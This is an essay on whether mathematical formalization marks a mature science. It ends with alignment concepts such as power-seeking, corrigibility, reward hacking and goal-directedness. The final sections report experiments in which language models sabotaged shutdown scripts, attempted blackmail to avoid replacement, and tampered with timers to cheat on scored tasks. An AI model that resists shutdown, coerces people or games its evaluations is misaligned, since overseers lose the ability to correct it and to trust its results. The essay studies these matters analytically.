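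Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff won one case but lost a second that was stronger for the plaintiff. A third case can then fall under both precedents, which require opposite outcomes. The paper extends Horty's approach by adding the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it, which lawyers use to decide which precedent prevails.

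These models can be used to check whether a set of decisions is consistent, which is hard to do by reading hundreds of opinions. But someone first has to choose the factors and decide which are present. A judge who had never thought about the time it takes to climb back into a truck could follow *Goodman* with perfect consistency. The same limitation would apply to machines that learn from precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts such machines with AI models that follow written principles.

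### What refinement case by case requires

Judges can refine a standard without defining it only under certain conditions, which negligence law happens to meet unusually well.

Legal standards need many cases to develop. New York's highest court took 64 years to extend liability from a mislabeled poison (Thomas v. Winchester, 1852) to a defective car (MacPherson v. Buick, 1916), and it got new examples only because products kept injuring people. Even many cases may not be enough. Judge Learned Hand could not find a general rule in thirteen cases about whether barge owners were liable when the bargee was absent.

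Someone must also have the authority to end a dispute. After 1916, the lower courts in New York had to follow *MacPherson* even if they disagreed with it, whereas taxonomists can go on disagreeing about a frog's classification.

Having the authority to apply a legal standard is not enough to refine it if nobody publishes reasons. Jurors have applied the standard of reasonable care in a huge number of cases, but they normally don't explain their verdicts, so later courts can learn little from them. Almost all the refinement described in this section comes from judges' written opinions. Because Cardozo explained what was wrong with getting out of the truck, other courts could apply his explanation to crossings quite different from Pokora's.

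Finally, people have to be able to survive the mistakes. Holmes's rule stood for seven years, and the correction in 1934 came too late to help Goodman's widow. But the courts, the railways and most drivers were still there, so Pokora could bring the next case.

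## Is formalization the mark of a mature science?

Philosophers have often judged sciences by how much mathematics they contain. Immanuel Kant set a strict standard in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786). He defined a science as a system of knowledge ordered by principles. He thought that in a *proper* science of nature the principles must also be necessarily true, and that we can know such truths about particular things only through mathematics. He concluded that a study of nature contains only as much proper science as it contains mathematics. He considered the chemistry of his day a systematic art, and psychology even further from being a science. Zammito (2017) points out in *"Proper science" and empirical laws* that this standard was especially awkward for chemistry, geology and biology, which were just emerging.

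The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, asked for numbers rather than necessary truths. In 1883 he told an audience of engineers that if you can't measure something, your knowledge of it is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind".

Suppes (1968), in *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, wanted scientists, or philosophers on their behalf, to state each theory in the language of set theory and list all its assumptions at the start. One of his reasons was that this can end pointless disputes. For example, physicists in the 1920s had two versions of quantum mechanics, one using continuous waves and the other using tables of numbers called matrices. A proof that both describe the same mathematical structure made the choice between them largely irrelevant.

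Another reason concerned claims of impossibility. The physicist Norman Campbell had said that direct comparisons alone are enough to build a scale for length but not for temperature, because temperatures don't add. Two equal rods laid end to end are twice as long as one, but combining two jars of gas at 20 degrees doesn't produce gas at 40 degrees. Suppes answered that a scale doesn't require addition. It is enough that people can tell whether the step from a to b is as large as the step from c to d, and that these comparisons obey a few simple axioms. The comparisons then determine the scale except for its zero and unit. This refutes Campbell's argument, though someone still has to find a way to compare steps in temperature.

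Suppes ended with a bolder claim, that formalization is the only general way to resolve conceptual conflicts in science objectively. Kant, Kelvin and Suppes wanted different things, but each could use an argument like this:

1. In a mature science, people settle disputes by tests that all sides accept.
2. They can agree on a test only if their concepts are exact.
3. Concepts become exact only when someone puts them into mathematics.
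4. Therefore a mature science is a mathematical one.

Taxonomists still disagree about what a species is, but this doesn't make biology a counterexample to the first premise. They can often find out whether two populations interbreed, so they can agree on the facts while disagreeing about the word. In the parts of psychology that Paul Meehl criticized in 1978, people lost interest in theories that nobody had refuted or established. That seems immature, so the first premise is roughly right. The other two premises are more doubtful.

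### Germ theory and plate tectonics

In May 1881 Louis Pasteur vaccinated 24 sheep against anthrax at a farm near Paris, left another 24 unvaccinated, and then injected all 48 with anthrax bacteria. Within about two days the unvaccinated sheep were dead, and nearly all the vaccinated ones were well. Spectators could see the result even if they had no exact idea of what a germ was.

Pasteur's rival Robert Koch tried to state what it takes to show that a microbe causes a disease. Researchers had to find the microbe in every sick animal and in no healthy one, grow it apart from other organisms, and produce the disease by injecting it. These conditions, stated in plain words, helped convince people that a bacterium causes tuberculosis, but they were too strict. Koch later found healthy people who carried the cholera bacterium, and viruses don't grow without living cells. Bacteriologists relaxed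 the conditions and kept the germ theory of disease.

Counting helped where the difference was harder to see. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow compared houses supplied by two water companies, one of which drew its water from a part of the Thames full of sewage. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by that company, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the other. This supports Kelvin more than Kant, because Snow measured the effect of the water without an exact definition of what was in it.

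In the 1960s geologists came to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of large moving plates. One of the best tests of the theory needed no numbers. The ridges on the ocean floor are broken into pieces, each lying to the side of the next. Geologists had assumed that faults had torn apart ridges that were once straight. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson proposed that the pieces had been out of line from the start, and that new sea floor spreads outwards from each of them.

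Suppose the northern piece of the ridge lies east of the southern piece. If the fault is tearing the ridge apart, the ground north of the fault moves east relative to the ground south of it. On Wilson's theory it moves west, because the ground north of the fault, between the two pieces, is moving west away from the northern piece, while the ground south of the fault is moving east away from the southern piece. In 1967 the seismologist Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to work out which way the ground had moved on such faults, and found that it had moved in the direction Wilson predicted.

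Wilson's concept was exact enough to predict a direction of movement, though he hadn't put it into equations. The mathematics followed almost at once, in 1967 and 1968, when Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan treated the plates as rigid caps turning on a sphere. This let them calculate how the direction and speed of movement vary along a whole boundary.

### Kelvin, Woodger and Hull

Mathematics can also make people confident of the wrong answer. In 1862 Kelvin calculated the age of the earth, assuming that it had started out equally hot throughout and had cooled by conduction ever since. The age is then

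t = T²/(πκG²),

where T is the starting temperature, G is how fast the temperature now rises with depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. With T = 3,900 °C, G = 36.5 °C per kilometre and κ = 37 square metres per year, this gives about 98 million years. Kelvin allowed a wide margin of error, but later favoured even lower figures. The right answer is about 4.5 billion years.

Kelvin's algebra was correct. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the earth could be far older if heat moves more easily in the deep interior, for example because the material there slowly circulates. The material does circulate, which is also why tectonic plates can move. Many geologists had thought that Kelvin allowed too little time. They had only rough estimates of how slowly rivers wear down land and lay down sediment, which was meagre knowledge by Kelvin's standard, but they were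 closer to the truth than he was.

In *The Axiomatic Method in Biology* (1937), the British biologist Joseph Woodger restated parts of genetics, embryology and taxonomy in symbolic logic. He started from undefined terms such as "part of", "before in time" and "cell", defined other concepts from them, and proved theorems. Few biologists learned the notation, and the theorems were mostly things they already knew.

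John Gregg continued this work in 1954 by treating each biological group as a set of organisms, and ran into a paradox. The platypus is the only known species in its genus, so the genus and the species have the same members and must be the same set. Yet biologists regard the two as different things. The project was still of some use, since Willi Hennig, whose method of classifying organisms by ancestry is now standard, drew on Woodger's and Gregg's definitions of a hierarchy.

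The Yale psychologist Clark Hull had much more influence. In 1940 he and five colleagues published *Mathematico-Deductive Theory of Rote Learning*, which has 18 postulates and 54 theorems about how people memorize lists of nonsense syllables. Psychologists admired it more than they used it. But his 1943 theory of behaviour, also a system of postulates, dominated American research on learning for about a decade. Its central quantity, habit strength, had its own unit, the hab.

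According to that theory, habits grow only through reward. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had already published evidence in 1930 that was hard to reconcile with this. They let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it, then put food at the end. Almost immediately, the rats did as well as others that had found food there every day. Tolman thought the rats had learned the layout earlier but had had no reason to use it. Hull revised his postulates. In 1954 Sigmund Koch argued in detail that many of the theory's quantities were only loosely connected to anything experimenters could observe, and by the end of the 1960s most psychologists had moved on from the theory.

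So Woodger's concepts were clear, but he learned little by formalizing them, while Hull made many predictions with symbols that didn't clearly refer to anything.

### Lines of force

Michael Faraday, who had little schooling and knew almost no mathematics, scattered iron filings around magnets and came to think of the surrounding space as full of curved *lines of force*. He found that moving a wire across these lines produces a current that depends on how many lines the wire cuts. Wilhelm Weber already had a mathematical theory in which electric charges act on one another directly across empty space, and anyone who judged the two theories by their exactness would have chosen his.

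James Clerk Maxwell began to turn Faraday's idea into equations in 1855. He later wrote that Faraday's way of thinking had been mathematical all along, though without the usual symbols. In 1846 Faraday had guessed that light might be a vibration of the lines of force. Maxwell's theory implied that the speed of such vibrations could be calculated from purely electrical measurements, including one that Weber had helped to make. He got 310,740 kilometres per second, close to the latest measurement of the speed of light at the time, 314,858 kilometres per second.

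Nobody could have derived that number from Faraday's words, but Maxwell found his equations by working out what those words implied. Weber, who had the measurement and a mathematical theory of his own, hadn't concluded that light is electromagnetic. Faraday's informal work and Maxwell's formal work were successive contributions to one theory, and each did something the other couldn't. In 1857 Faraday asked Maxwell whether mathematicians could also state their results in ordinary language, "translating them out of their hieroglyphics", so that experimenters could use them.

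### Knowing what to measure

Maxwell thought that observation comes before measurement in science. In his *Introductory Lecture on Experimental Physics*, he said that the aim of experimental research is "to measure something which we have already seen".

The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar argument in 1961. He thought the theory usually has to come first, although textbooks give the impression that scientists collect measurements until a law appears. Scientists often can't get useful numbers, he wrote, "until they know what numbers they should be making nature yield" (quoted in Fisher, *Kuhn and Measurement*).

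Bokulich and Bocchi explain why in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*. The "law" in their title was Kuhn's joke that no experiment gives quite the expected number. Newton's theory describes an ideal pendulum, but the string of a real one has weight, and air slows the bob. A physicist needs theory to calculate how much to allow for each. Measurements of the speed of light needed similar corrections. In 1907 Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey put it at 299,710 kilometres per second, give or take 30, and in 1927 Albert Michelson put it at 299,796, give or take 4. Raymond Birge later corrected Rosa and Dorsey's data by better methods and got 299,790.

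Scientists also have to decide how closely theory and measurement should agree. According to Kuhn, specialists in spectra expected agreement to six or eight digits, while people who calculated the brightness of stars were often content to be within a factor of ten.

This counts against Kelvin, because it makes good measurements as much a result of understanding as a source of it. But Kuhn also thought measurement was the best way to show when a theory was in trouble. Astronomers discovered Neptune because Uranus was slightly out of place, which they could notice only because they had used Newton's theory to calculate exactly where it should have been.

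Ernst Mayr, who had argued with Haldane about the value of mathematics in genetics, denied that physics was the right model for biology. He saw biology as an autonomous science that advances mainly through new concepts, such as common descent and natural selection, because most generalizations about living things have exceptions. This describes Darwin's work well and is a good reply to Kant, but it doesn't show that biologists can answer all their questions in words. Mayr himself admitted that mathematics was needed to show that natural selection had had enough time to work.

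### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists are now having a version of this argument about their own field. Meehl had complained that most of their theories predict only that two things will be related. Almost any two psychological variables are at least weakly related, so a large enough sample will confirm almost any such theory. Nettle, adapting a Soviet joke, describes the result as bosses pretending to have theories and researchers pretending to test them.

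Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible hands and fine calipers*, think the remedy is to turn verbal theories into formal models. Their main example is David Clark's 1986 theory of panic attacks. Someone notices a racing heart, takes it as a sign of danger, becomes more aroused, sees even more danger, and so on in a vicious circle. One of their equations is

A′ = A + α(νT − A),

where A is arousal now, A′ is arousal at the next step, T is perceived threat, ν is the strength of threat's effect on arousal, and α limits how fast arousal can change.

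A simplified version shows how much Clark's description leaves unspecified. If α and ν are both 1, arousal at the next step equals the current threat. Suppose running upstairs raises someone's arousal to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clark says arousal increases perceived threat, but not by how much. Threat might be proportional to arousal, as in T = 0.9A, or it might rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off, as in T = 3A² − 2A³.

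| Step | Arousal if T = 0.9A | Arousal if T = 3A² − 2A³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Both versions fit Clark's description, but the first predicts that the person will calm down and the second that they will panic. In the second version, a smaller jolt of 0.4 would have faded, because the tipping point is 0.5. The proportional version can't have a tipping point, because every jolt fades if the constant is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. So it can't explain why people usually ignore a fast heartbeat but occasionally panic.

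Robinaugh and colleagues tried a straight line and an S-shaped curve for each of the two effects, and added a mechanism that calms very high arousal. The model produced sudden attacks that then subsided only when threat depended on arousal through an S-shaped curve and arousal depended on threat through a straight line. With two straight lines, a jolt led to lasting moderate anxiety. Other constants might change which versions succeed, so Clark would have had to specify the constants too.

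They found a similar gap in the theory that couples tend to be about equally attractive because everyone seeks the most attractive partner available. In simulations, this behavior produces well-matched couples if people judge a partner by overall distance from their ideal, but not if they count how many of the partner's traits are good enough.

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that psychology has more basic problems than a lack of equations, including a shortage of well-established phenomena to explain. Hundreds of studies seemed to show that self-control is a limited resource that people use up, but a joint replication by many laboratories in 2016 found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. An equation for how fast self-control runs out would have precisely described an effect that may not exist. Darwin, by contrast,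 had evidence that other people could check and that any rival theory also had to explain.

The other problem is that psychologists often don't know whether they are measuring what they think they are. For example, two people can both be diagnosed with major depression without sharing any symptoms. Eronen and Romeijn (2020) add in *Philosophy of science and the formalization of psychological theory* that even physicists had to clarify their concepts before they could formalize their theories. Newton needed concepts such as mass and force in place of Aristotle's "natural motion", and he relied on others' careful definitions of velocity and acceleration.

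The two sides disagree less than it seems. Robinaugh and colleagues also say that theorists need well-established phenomena, and they chose panic attacks, which certainly occur. Building the model showed them that they needed to know how perceived threat rises with arousal, which hardly anyone had studied. They assumed an S-shaped curve, partly because people are often mildly aroused without feeling threatened. So psychologists can start writing equations before they finish their conceptual work, as long as the phenomenon they are modeling is well established.

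Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, is more sceptical. When a prediction fails, psychologists can blame the questionnaire, the sample or some unknown influence, and an exact prediction is just as easy to excuse if nobody knows whether the measurements are valid. He thinks theories mainly need to be more specific about what their terms refer to. "Stress", for instance, can mean a state of the body or a feeling, and until a psychologist decides which, nobody can say whether the hormone cortisol is a good measure of it. He concludes that formal models are neither necessary nor sufficient for testable theories, and could make things worse if they replace careful verbal work.

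He is right that they aren't sufficient, as Hull's career shows. Wilson's prediction about earthquakes shows that they aren't always necessary. But no one could work out what a loop between "arousal" and "threat" does just by being more specific about the two terms.

Others also locate the trouble in concepts and measurement. *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl, 2025) introduces 15 articles which argue that bad research habits are only a symptom of deeper faults. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* identifies one such fault as treating differences between people as if they were changes within a person. Skilled typists, for example, are both faster and more accurate than beginners, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. An equation that relates speed to errors across many typists could therefore fit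 the data well and still be wrong about how each typist's errors change with speed.

On the other side, Rich (2024), in *The Whys and Hows of Theory*, defends economists' practice of modelling a complicated system one part at a time, despite its drawbacks, and contrasts it with the neglect of theory in much of psychology. Neither side has changed psychology much so far. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* reports little progress on theory in social psychology and predicts that measurement may have to wait for a third crisis.

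### When a science needs mathematics

Suppes conceded that none of the historically important papers on relativity and quantum mechanics met his standard of formalization. These papers were full of equations, so they don't support doing physics in words alone, but they do show that physicists settled some very deep disputes without first listing all their assumptions. He later acknowledged, in *Heuristics and the Axiomatic Method*, that not everyone agrees the axiomatic method is always useful.

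A weaker thesis still holds for particular questions, though not for whole sciences. Scientists need mathematics when they can't otherwise work out what their assumptions imply. Pasteur's audience could easily see what his theory implied about the sheep, but nobody can reliably tell without calculating what a vicious circle implies, or how fast a vibration in Faraday's lines of force would travel. Claims that something is impossible usually need mathematics too, as Turing's and Shannon's did.

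The thesis holds only if the symbols refer to something people can recognize and, if the theory gives numbers, measure. Otherwise, people can still use mathematics to work out what the assumptions imply, but they can't find out whether the assumptions are true.

This makes the amount of mathematics in a field a poor guide to its maturity, since a field may have little because its questions don't require it, or a lot because its members admire it. It also means a field can be mature about some questions and not others. In 1900, geologists could order the rock layers across most of Europe correctly, using little more than the fossils in them, but they couldn't date any layer to within a factor of ten.

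## Alignment concepts that have been given mathematical definitions

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published a research agenda called *agent foundations* for developing a mathematical theory of agents, goals and decisions as a basis for AI alignment. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 update our new research directions* that the work was meant to produce *deconfusion* rather than direct instructions for building a safe system. He described deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

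His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty he no longer had this problem, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians worked out after 1700. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused as he had been, though he was no better a mathematician than they were.

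Soares thinks formalization helps people pass ideas on accurately, and he cites Maxwell's equations, which formalized Faraday's lines of force. But an example from his own field shows that deconfusion doesn't require formal mathematics. He says discussions of AI risk in 1998 went in circles, with people saying things like "we could just unplug it". By 2018, a 14-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which contains hardly any mathematics.

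### Power-seeking

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care to prevent this, because it can't win games while it's off. Being turned off would also stop an AI from achieving almost any other goal. Omohundro expected AI systems to acquire resources and protect their goals from change for similar reasons. Bostrom called such aims *convergent instrumental goals*, and many later writers treat them all as forms of seeking power.

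Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy earns as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

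V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is an average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or walk down a corridor to three rooms, choose one and stay there forever. Each of the four end states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot cares only about its long-run average reward. Being off is worth ½ on average, while the best of the three rooms is worth ¾ on average, so the corridor gives the robot more power. The corridor is also the better choice for three quarters of reward assignments, since each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

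The result doesn't depend on this particular kind of randomness. For any four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as the smaller. In Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state and surviving leads to thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

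This result does not follow automatically from their definition of power as the ability to achieve goals, because they also found exceptions. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, yet the action leading to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Omohundro's informal argument gives no reason to expect such exceptions.

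### Optimal policies and trained systems

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. They pointed out that learned policies are rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random.

Later theorems dropped some of these assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent can be non-optimal, as long as changing its goal can redirect its choices towards other outcomes. This is true of many decision-makers that make mistakes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered goals that an agent learns in training. Many goals would produce the same behaviour in training, because they differ only about situations that never came up. Krakovna and Kramár argued that an agent with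 one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from such results that power-seeking is no longer just a hypothesis about future superintelligence, because people have proved or measured it wherever they currently can. This overstates what the proofs show. They count possible goals, and a count predicts behaviour only if training selects among those goals roughly evenly, which nobody has shown.

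Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the problem by replacing the robot's off state with Dreamland, where the robot can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, one for each number of sheep, it contains the best of the 13 end states for 10 out of 13 reward assignments. By the same reasoning as before, the robot will probably choose Dreamland, which would solve the shutdown problem. The natural objection is that a sensible agent wouldn't care how many sheep it had counted, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, and the original argument relied on that number.

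I think this weakens the theorem more than it weakens Omohundro's argument, which didn't involve counting states. He gave a reason why a robot that wants to win at chess would avoid being switched off, and that reason applies equally to Dreamland, where there is no chess.

Thorstad has another objection to both Omohundro's argument and the theorems. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI systems will disempower humanity, we'd have to show that they want power enough to override everything else they value, and neither does this.

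Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He formalized the idea for any agent that maximizes expected utility, and found that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses. But he proved that without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. Suppose option A lets an agent choose between two outcomes. Option B lets it choose among three others, but it gets its choice only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a fixed fourth outcome. The table shows how the chance of a good result depends on how many outcomes the agent considers good.

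| Chance that the agent considers any given outcome good | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

A fussy agent does slightly better with B, and an easygoing one with A. Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour better when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome is better off whatever its goals.

### Corrigibility

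An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction. In 2015 Soares and three colleagues listed what this requires. The AI should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and create only agents that are also corrigible.

They then examined a proposal called *utility indifference*. It gives the AI an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, and a different goal, shutting down, which takes over if someone presses a button. To stop the AI from caring whether anyone presses it, the designers add compensation. Let N be the utility the AI expects if nobody presses the button, S the utility it expects from shutting down if someone does, and p the probability that someone does. The compensation is N − S, so the AI's total expected utility is

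(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

The p disappears from the formula, so the AI has no direct reason to prevent or encourage a press. The problem is that the AI maximizes N, so it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If it can make one more paperclip from the copper wire that connects the button, it will take the wire.

The AI may also try to get itself shut down. Suppose its machine makes 100 paperclips on a good day and 20 on a bad one, and half the days are bad. If button presses don't depend on the kind of day, N is 60. But if the AI arranges for someone to press the button on every bad day, "nobody presses the button" implies a good day, so N rises to 100, and the compensation on bad days rises with it. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". They could prevent it by calculating N as if some outside cause had kept people from pressing the button, but the AI still had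 no reason to protect the wire. Making the AI indifferent to the button sounds sensible in English, and people needed the algebra to see that it was a bad idea.

The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, models an AI that wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to the user. Going ahead is worth −5 on average. If the AI lets the user switch it off when the plan is bad, it can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so it doesn't disable the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this works only if the AI is already trying to satisfy the user's preferences, and getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem. The paper offers a method that can start from any goal. Roughly, an AI that accepts an update gets the reward it predicted it would earn if it could prevent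 the update without penalty, so it gains nothing by resisting.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives an AI five utilities in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch working come before the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. The paper proves that an AI that maximizes these utilities is corrigible in a one-round version of the off-switch game. It also uses Turing's undecidability result to prove that if an attacker can modify the AI freely, no general method can determine whether the modified AI will ever violate corrigibility.

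These definitions leave out much of the informal concept. The proof uses a variable called ButtonFunctional, which is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and someone has to decide what counts as working. Even when the switch works, the people in charge may not know that they should use it. The criteria that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2023 therefore also require the AI to keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown when it would help.

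Researchers also disagree about how an AI should treat its shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the problem to two requirements: an AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it shouldn't try to prevent or cause a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a press, because we may well want an AI to ask for its own shutdown if it is about to cause a catastrophe. It also limits the requirements to specified circumstances, since the right response may vary by situation. That seems sensible, but the definition then depends on a list of circumstances that nobody has written, much as the legal standard of reasonable care does.

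### Reward hacking

Researchers rewarded an agent in a simple simulated garden for having few visibly dry tomatoes. Thorstad recounts that the agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the *proxy* it was given but does badly at what its designers wanted.

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the first widely used formal definition. A proxy is *hackable* if the agent can switch from one policy to another in a way that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose a household robot has these options:

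| Policy | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Clean thoroughly every day | 3 | 3 |
| Tidy up every day | 2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean thoroughly and do nothing on alternate days | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly. But a robot that switches from tidying up to alternating raises its proxy reward from 1 to 1.5 and lowers its true reward from 2 to 1.5, so the proxy is hackable.

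Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly always possible. If the agent can choose any policy, including every mixture, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Each reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state. Unless one of those conditions holds, the agent can shift its time between states so that one sum goes up and the other goes down. Unhackable proxies can exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies, such as the first three in the table.

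The theorem is surprisingly strong, partly because the definition covers so much. In this example, a robot that maximizes proxy reward will clean thoroughly every day, which is what its owner wants, and few people would call that reward hacking. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to ordinary usage. They start from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when an agent optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. They also derived a remedy, which is to penalize the agent for visiting states much more or less often than the reference policy does.

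Both definitions take the true reward as given, but designers use proxies because they can't write the true reward down. To check a proxy for, say, "helpful answers" with either definition, they would need to judge separately which answers are helpful.

### Goal-directedness

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a common argument for AI risk, that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans and will work against us if its goals are even slightly wrong. The argument concerns systems that pursue goals, so we would like to know which systems do. An average chess player is trying to win, for example, while a falling rock isn't trying to do anything. We can't define a goal-directed system as one that maximizes some reward function, because every system does, including the rock. We can always invent a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the system does and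 0 for anything else.

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure instead: how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some mistakes, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse faces four doors, with cheese behind one, and picks that door 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Assuming that it wants cheese improves our predictions by about 0.64 bits per choice, out of a possible 2. The measure handles imperfect agents well, but someone still has to choose which goals to allow, and a clockwork toy would get the highest possible score if "do exactly what it does" were one of them.

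Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, spent a long time on goal-directedness. He first argued that researchers should work from philosophical intuitions about goals and not from the concept's uses. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* he wrote that this was a mistake, which had slowed him down because he couldn't tell whether a digression was relevant and he missed several promising approaches. One use of the concept is to replace optimal policies in arguments about AI. Even AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, doesn't play optimally, and optimal play often depends on subtle tricks that nobody could find without an exhaustive search. A definition for this purpose has to count the average chess player as goal-directed, since that player tries hard to win but often loses.

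Shimi also admitted to having rushed into mathematics, and he described two traps. In one, which he calls obsessive formalization, a researcher quickly invents a definition, feels relieved to be doing mathematics again, and studies the definition without checking that it fits the original idea. The other trap is to judge the result by mathematicians' standards, preferring advanced, elegant or very general definitions to accurate ones. He thinks most deconfusion needs only basic mathematics, such as graphs and probabilities. (He gives people from philosophy and most social sciences the opposite advice, to build more models.)

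Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, told Shimi that he deliberately keeps his ideas vague until they reach their final mathematical form. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, recommends starting with one use for the concept, working out what that use requires, then moving on to others. He doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three uses, and compares the process to finding a point on a map by triangulation. *Math That Clicks* suggests also checking that a reader can recover the concept from the mathematics.

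Reward hacking shows why Wentworth's advice is useful. Skalse and colleagues' definition works well for determining whether a proxy can ever be completely safe, but badly for predicting whether a particular robot will misbehave. Trying the definition on both questions would have revealed this limitation.

### Testing the predictions without the definitions

Researchers have tested Omohundro's prediction on language models without a formal definition of power. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could edit the shutdown script. Even when the instructions said to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the script in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. In later tests with more models and differently worded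 instructions, one model did so in up to 97 per cent of runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions left it unclear to the models whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models, which usually reduced sabotage, but some models still resisted shutdown.

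This explanation counts against the idea that the models fear being switched off, but Omohundro never said they would. He predicted that a system would resist shutdown because it had a task to finish, and the models seem to have done that. He didn't predict how much a sentence in the instructions could change the result, and a count of reward functions doesn't predict it either.

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The models almost never misbehaved when they faced no threat of replacement and their goal didn't conflict with the company's. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs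 where it said the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This makes it less likely that the models were only playing a part in a contrived story, though what a model writes about its beliefs isn't a reliable guide to why it acts.

The evidence on reward hacking is easier to interpret. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at research engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the timer when it was supposed to make a program faster. On other tasks, where o3 usually couldn't see how METR would score it, it cheated in less than 1 per cent of attempts.

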